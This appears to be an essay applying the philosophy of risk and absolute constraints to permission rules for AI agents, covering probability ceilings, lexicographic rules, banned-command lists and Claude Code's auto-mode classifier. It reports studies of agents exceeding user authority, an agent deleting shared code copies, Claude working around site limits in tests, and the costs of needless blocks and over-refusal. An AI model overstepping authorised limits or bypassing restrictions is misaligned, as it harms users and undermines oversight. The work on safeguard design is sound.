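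The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that precautions must be consistent and proportionate. A version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid, and if several precautions pass this test, people should prefer the cheapest.

Suppose a firm refuses any permissions change that could conceivably cause a disaster. If the change would close a security hole, refusing it could conceivably cause a disaster too, so this version of the principle fails Steel's test. The firm could instead count a danger only if an engineer can describe each step that would lead to it. If the danger from leaving the hole open meets this standard and the danger that the change will cause an outage does not, the firm should make the change.

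Steel's reply shows that a precautionary rule can give useful advice. But if the evidence for both dangers is equally good, the firm still needs a way to compare them. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a numerical version of the principle, using ranked scores like those in a lexicographic rule. According to the paper, Steel seems to think such a version is impossible and unnecessary.

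### When the safest option always wins

A lexicographic rule avoids paralysis because it compares the options with each other instead of testing each one against a limit. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would each cure the disease, but the chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for the first, 1% for the second and 1 in 100 million for the third. A ban on any risk of death rules out all three medicines and withholding treatment. Under a lexicographic rule, the doctor gives the third medicine because it carries the lowest risk of death.

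The rule works badly when the safest option achieves nothing. Suppose one action has a 0.9999-in-a-billion chance of disaster and no benefit, while another has a 1-in-a-billion chance and would earn $1 million. The rule requires the firm to choose the first, giving up $1 million to reduce the chance of disaster by 1 in 10 trillion. At that rate, the firm would pay $10 quintillion for each disaster prevented.

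Lee-Stronach defends lexicographic rules in *Morality, Uncertainty* but accepts that they give the slightest chance of serving the higher goal priority over any guaranteed benefit, however large. An agent that followed such a rule would still act, but it might get very little done.

### Actions that cannot break the rule

Another reply is that a strict rule can be written so that most actions have no chance of breaking it. Huemer considers the doctrine of double effect, under which people must never intentionally harm the innocent but may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who doesn't know whether a bomb will kill civilians may still feel certain of not intending to kill them.

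Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions, and shows that a rule about intentions is hard to define precisely. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could claim not to have intended to harm innocent people, since the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. A firm could likewise excuse an agent that deleted a database by saying that the agent aimed only to free up space.

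A hard ban on specific commands doesn't cause this paralysis, because most commands are not on the list and an agent that does nothing issues no command. But it avoids paralysis by ignoring any harm that comes from permitted commands or from doing nothing.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The usual fix is to set a probability threshold and ignore any chance of disaster below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it would also solve Pascal's mugging, since a firm could ignore any threat that was improbable enough. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, suggests that the threshold could vary with the stakes and how much time a person has to decide.

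The result can depend on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. In an example from Martin Smith, a pile contains 10 million pills that look the same. Ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Someone wants to give a friend with a headache one pill at random, and ignores any risk below 1 in 5 million. If "the friend is poisoned" counts as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the person may ignore all ten.

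Grouping equally bad outcomes does not solve the problem. Suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second would kill two, and so on. Because these outcomes are not equally bad, the person would list them separately and ignore them all, although more lives are at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is no better. Each painkiller also has only a 1-in-10-million chance of being chosen, so the person would have to ignore every possible outcome.

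An agent's risk assessment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a permissions change could expose any of 100 firms, each through a different fault with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the assessment lists the 100 risks separately, none exceeds 1 in 5 million, but the chance of exposing at least one firm is about 1 in 100,000. The operator could avoid this error by defining a disaster in advance and adding up the probabilities of every outcome at least that bad. This method also gives the sensible answer in both versions of the pill example.

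Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car has a fatal crash on a short trip, there should be some special explanation, such as a pedestrian running into the road. If someone takes a random pill from a pile that contains poisoned ones and gets a poisoned pill, no special explanation is needed, even if each poisoned pill is listed as a separate outcome.

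By this test, PocketOS could not have ignored the risk of its agent deleting the wrong volume, because a mix-up is unsurprising when two volumes have the same name. But the test can be much stricter than a ceiling. Taking the one poisoned pill out of 10 billion would need no more explanation than taking the one out of ten, so the person could never ignore the risk.

### Safe one at a time, forbidden together

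Grouping actions causes a similar problem. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the skier, but does not know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose a rule against killing innocent people allows the rescuer to shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. If there are two such skiers, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, the rule allows the rescuer to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

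Huemer argues that this breaks a plausible principle. If each of two actions is right whether or not a person also takes the other, it should be right to take both. The principle does not apply if one action changes the effect of the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, cutting one is right only if nobody cuts the other. Shooting one skier, however, does not affect whether the other is innocent.

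A firm could apply its ceiling to each action, to each task, or to a whole deployment, meaning everything its agents do in a year. If the ceiling is 1 in 50,000 and each action carries a one-in-a-million risk, the choice determines whether the work can go ahead:

| What the firm assesses | Actions | Chance of disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 1 in a million | Allowed |
| One task | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Refused |
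| One year's deployment | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Refused |

With a ceiling per action, an agent could get a dangerous task approved by dividing it into small enough steps.

Lee-Stronach proves that changing the ceiling does not solve the problem. Suppose a rule forbids some options and permits others based only on each option's own risk. If each good or bad feature of an action counts the same whatever else is true of the action, the rule will sometimes give a different answer for a series of actions than for its parts.

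### A ceiling on the total

A firm could apply the ceiling to the whole series, which would support a limit for each deployment. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Suppose a society will accept at most a 1% chance of ever punishing an innocent person. Even if its courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000 or less, a million convictions at that limit would almost certainly include an innocent person.

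It is also unclear whose actions should count towards the total. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof must rise with each trial. If each jury counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure in its next case, while a new jury needs to be only 95% sure.

Such differences are unfair to defendants but cause less trouble for software. If an agent can make a change by itself in January but must ask a person in December because it has used up its yearly allowance, the firm has treated nobody unjustly. But the firm must define a deployment carefully, because if it starts a new one every month with a fresh allowance, it accepts about 12 times as much risk over the year.

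### A ceiling for each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Smith and Jackson that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups. Each skier can object only to being shot themselves. They conclude that the rescuer may shoot both, since shooting one skier does not make the other more likely to be innocent.

For agents, this would support a ceiling on the risk to each customer. If every action affects a different customer, this is the same as a ceiling on the risk of each action. If several actions affect the same customer, the firm has to add up their risks, much as Chen's gate adds up one customer's coupons. A permissions change on a shared system affects everyone connected to it, so its risk counts against every customer's ceiling.

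Huemer objects that a rule like this rewards choosing victims at random. In his example, a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the rule allows at most a 10% chance of killing any particular innocent person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may launch the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

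An agent could exploit the same gap without anyone intending it. If the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 per customer, the agent is allowed to wipe the records of one customer chosen at random from 10,000, because each customer's risk is only 1 in 10,000, even though someone is certain to lose their data. A firm that sets a ceiling for each customer therefore also needs to limit the total harm.

### A limit on what convenience is worth

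People accept small risks to others every day. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the example of driving to a shop for popcorn and chocolate. Each trip seems permissible, but if enough people make enough trips, someone will eventually die as a result. Anyone who thinks that no number of small pleasures can outweigh a life has to explain why the trips are permissible.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend such priorities using ordinary expected utility. One way is to cap the total value of lesser goods when they compete with something more important. Each additional convenience then adds less than the one before, so no number of them can outweigh a certain disaster, though they can still outweigh a small enough chance of one.

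Suppose a firm counts a disaster as a $50 million loss and values all the convenience its agents provide at no more than $1 million. Convenience then cannot justify more than a 2% chance of disaster. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk, the agents must stop after at most about 20,000 actions. This supports a limit for each deployment, because the firm has to value all the convenience together. If it valued each action separately, their total value could grow without limit.

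Lee-Stronach recognises that someone could ask why one person's benefit should count for less because other people benefit too. He answers that the value of doing good can depend on not wronging anyone to achieve it. This answer makes sense when an agent saves its owner time by putting other people's data at risk. It is less convincing when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit and have agreed to both.

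### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Refusing to act can be riskier than acting. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's network at night sees signs of ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The agent could disconnect the servers at once, with a 0.1% chance of permanently corrupting the customer records, or wait 20 minutes for the on-call engineer to respond. There is a 50% chance that the attack is real and, if it is, a 10% chance that it will destroy the records in that time. Waiting therefore carries a 5% risk of losing the records, 50 times the risk from disconnecting the servers.

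| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | Disconnect |
| Lexicographic safety | Disconnect |
| Ceiling of 1 in 50,000 on actions only | Wait |
| Ceiling of 1 in 50,000 on every option, including waiting | Neither is allowed |
| Ban on disconnecting servers | Wait |

The ceiling on actions leads to the more dangerous choice because it doesn't cover the risk of waiting. If the firm also applies the ceiling to waiting, it gets the paralysis that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. Lee-Stronach shows that any rule with a fixed ceiling has this weakness, because it forbids every option above the ceiling, even if one is less wrong than another and just as good in every other way.

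The firm could add a rule that the agent should take the least dangerous option if every option exceeds the ceiling. But the decision would then rest on the agent's own estimates, and a false alarm could shut down the company. It may be better to prepare a smaller step in advance, such as having the agent cut the connection between the servers and the backups. The engineer can restore that connection in seconds. Cutting it would not stop the attack, but it would keep a clean copy of the records out of the attacker's reach.

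Most agent tasks can wait. If a request to delete old files is held until morning, usually nothing gets worse, so refusing is a sensible default. A firm needs a different default for agents whose job is to respond to emergencies.

### The price of avoiding paralysis

Defenders of expected loss can avoid paralysis without a ceiling. Huemer suggests that if the certainty of doing something terrible counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of doing it counts with weight p × W. A tiny risk then counts only a little. Listing the ten poisoned pills separately makes no difference, because their expected losses add up to the same total. The same is true of a series of actions, unless one loss would prevent the later actions.

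The drawback is that a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Suppose a firm counts the exposure of its customers' records as a $50 million loss. A contract worth $6 million would justify a 10% chance of exposing the records, and a contract worth $60 million would justify exposing them on purpose. In a case that Lee-Stronach discusses, a society can best secure its future happiness by having one innocent child tortured. If the value of happiness adds up without limit, the torture has the higher expected value once enough people benefit.

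Huemer accepts that justice and individual rights can be outweighed, but only in extreme circumstances, and he sees no evidence for a stricter view. This is reasonable for people, who rarely face such extreme choices. It is riskier for an agent that estimates benefits itself, because Pascal's mugging can use promises as well as threats. If the firm counts all benefits to itself as worth at most $1 million, even a promise of $10 billion cannot justify more than a 2% chance of exposing its customers.

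## Can a list of forbidden actions be complete?

A firm that doesn't trust its agent to weigh promised benefits against its customers' data can forbid exposing the data at all. But a list of forbidden actions covers only what its authors thought of and managed to put into words. Suppose a couple going on holiday leave rules for their house-sitter. The rules can fail in four ways:

| Gap | Rule | What happens |
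|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the harmful action | No smoking and no parties | The sitter rents out the spare room |
| An unlisted action causes a listed outcome | Keep the front door shut so that the cat can't escape | The cat leaves through a window that the sitter opened |
| Permitted actions do harm together | The sitter may post photos of the house and mention when the owners return | A burglar who sees both knows which house is empty and for how long |
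| People disagree about a term | No overnight guests | A friend stays until 4 a.m. |

Adding entries to the list helps with harms that nobody had thought of, but it is a slow way to deal with harmful combinations of permitted actions. For an agent with 50 permitted actions, someone would have to check 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. The task is harder with several agents, because *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that agents can jointly carry out an action that none of them could carry out alone, much as a buyer can split a large order to stay under a spending cap.

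Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for one dangerous combination, in which an agent reads data and then contacts an outside address. In 29 recorded runs where attackers had manipulated an agent, they could identify the action that served the attacker. Requiring approval before any action that changes something would have caught 18 of the 29. Also requiring it when an agent that had read data tried to contact an unapproved address would have caught all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the extra rule would have raised approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. However, the 11 extra catches all depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The rule also exists only because somebody had already thought of this combination.

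### Banning commands or banning outcomes

Software can enforce a ban on a command just by matching text, but the ban misses any other way of doing the same thing. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined 1,709 real lists of banned commands. For each operation, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one way of doing it.

A ban on an outcome, such as losing customer data, covers every action that leads to it, including actions nobody has thought of. But to apply the ban, a person or a model must predict what each action will do.

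Claude Code's auto mode combines the two approaches. When a user turns it on, it suspends any permission rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", so some risky permissions will remain in force. The classifier judges the actions that reach it by their real effect instead of their wording. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes and then runs a program, it evaluates what the program would do.

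This catches dangerous actions with harmless-looking wording, but the classifier can still be wrong about what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

Bans on outcomes also need a probability threshold, or they would block nearly every action. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies its hard constraints when Claude knows that it would be doing something forbidden or thinks this "quite likely". In less certain cases, Claude should weigh the considerations as usual. A permissions change with a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster falls far below that threshold, so these bans don't help with the rare accidents that are hardest to judge by expected loss.

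A firm can sometimes get the advantages of both kinds of ban by putting the limit on the thing it wants to protect. Delayed deletion, for example, protects a file whichever command the agent uses to delete it. No such setting exists for an outcome like insulting a customer.

### The limits that users leave unsaid

A user's instruction also sets limits, most of which the user never states. Someone who asks which emails could be deleted has not asked the agent to delete any. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents respect such limits. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, covering ten areas that included office work, travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified what counted as finishing and which actions went beyond what the user had authorized. The software did not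 block those actions, but the agent could always finish without them and could ask a simulated user questions.

The researchers ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They used two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

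In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than under malicious instructions (17.6%). A firm that writes its list with only attackers in mind will therefore miss a common cause of overstepping.

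Every task included some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. It also leaves out any overstepping that the researchers had not listed for a given task, so the count has the same kind of gap as a list of forbidden actions.

Judges disagreed even about the listed actions. In one task, a performer asked the AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human judge thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated the extra details as context.

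Agents overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, or agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were already being careful. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked and overstepped, it had already overstepped before it first asked.

### What it costs to cover the gaps

One remedy is to permit only listed actions. This blocks any action that nobody foresaw, whether harmful or useful. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests, such as checking a bank balance, and gave them tools that could read private data. Without restrictions, every model called more tools than it needed. When the models could use only the tools that each request required, the number of calls fell to about the necessary level, and the models still made 95% of the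 necessary calls.

That result depends on knowing in advance which tools a task needs, and a firm seldom does. When the researchers also permitted tools the task didn't need, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number of those tools. An exact list also blocks some calls that people would want. People who judged 340 of the unnecessary calls wanted about 12% of them, and 16% when the request was vague.

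A firm could instead assume that any action the system doesn't recognise is of the most dangerous kind. Waghmare and Sufi class unrecognised tools as irreversible, so their use needs a person's approval by default. Of the 536 tools they had classified, 68% were read-only or fully restorable and needed no extra approval. If unrecognised tools are similar, about two in three approvals for them would be unnecessary.

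The real proportion could be lower, because the classifications are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more dangerous class.

A single tool, like a click in Magentic-UI, can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) contrasts a bulk deletion with a filter and one without. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, rates each tool by the least reversible effect it could have. An agent with a general command line could do almost anything, so by default the system has a person review every command the agent runs there, even harmless ones.

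Similarly, Claude Code treats a server or storage location as outside the firm unless the firm has listed it. According to Anthropic, one of the most common needless blocks occurs when the agent tries to send code to the firm's own repositories.

The remaining option is a general rule behind the list. Under Claude Code's rule, anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic could catch more overeager actions by skipping the classifier's slower second look, but this would block more ordinary work:

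| Check | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check that blocks when in doubt | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then a slower look at whatever it blocked | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Over 10,000 actions, using the quick check alone would stop about one more overeager action and cause about 810 more needless blocks. Those extra blocks are worth accepting for deletions that nobody can undo, but not for edits to a draft, so a firm could reserve this stricter check for irreversible actions.

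Needless blocks also do less harm if the agent can carry on working. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### When prohibitions conflict

The longer a list gets, the more likely it is that two of its rules conflict. Anthropic avoids this by making each hard constraint a limit on what Claude does. For example, Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but no constraint requires it to prevent one. Refusing to act never breaks a constraint, so Claude can always satisfy all of them.

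Rules that tell an agent always to prevent something don't have this advantage. An agent that must always prevent data leaks might have to read every employee's email. If attackers struck two servers at once and the agent could disconnect only one, it would break the rule whatever it did.

An absolute ban on an action, like Nozick's side constraints, may require an agent to stand by while something terrible happens. Anthropic accepts that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack, because Anthropic values predictable behaviour more than getting such unusual cases right. It also warns that refusing too often has serious drawbacks.

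Some rules worded as bans require action. Suppose a clinic tells its agent never to delete a record that a court has requested, and never to keep a record after the patient asks for its erasure. The second rule is an order to delete. If a patient asks for the erasure of a record that a court has requested, the agent breaks a rule whether it deletes the record or keeps it. The clinic could decide which rule takes priority, or have the agent pass all erasure requests to a person.

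Refusing to act may also fail when an action is already under way. Suppose an agent schedules a payment to a supplier on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier appears on a list of companies the firm must never pay. If the agent is forbidden to cancel payments, cancelling breaks one rule and doing nothing lets the money go to a banned supplier. OpenAI's instruction to do nothing when two root rules conflict would not help here. The firm needs a safe default for unfinished actions, such as a hold that stops the payment until a person reviews it.

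### Revising a list after new harms

Claude Code's rules can change quickly. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and updates the built-in rules in new releases. Firms receive these updates automatically unless they have replaced the default rules.

Firms and users can also revise their own rules as problems come up, but they are more likely to notice a needless block, which interrupts someone, than a harmful action that gets through. After blocking several actions, Claude Code offers to draft a description of what the user trusts. Revisions prompted by blocks will tend to loosen the rules.

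Only Anthropic can change Claude's constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks the company to commit to consulting Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. Outsiders can at least object to changes in OpenAI's Model Spec afterwards, as Mowshowitz did. Changing the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act takes new legislation, so the list is hard to weaken quietly but slow to extend.

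Right after a new kind of harm, people may not know which narrow rule would prevent the next case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Such a broad ban also stops useful tests, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will try next.

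Revising a list of forbidden actions after each incident works only if the firm survives the incident. If the first bad permissions change exposes every connected firm's data, a rule against such changes comes too late to protect that data. A firm can learn more safely from requests its reviewers or software refused, which show what the agent would have done but caused no damage.
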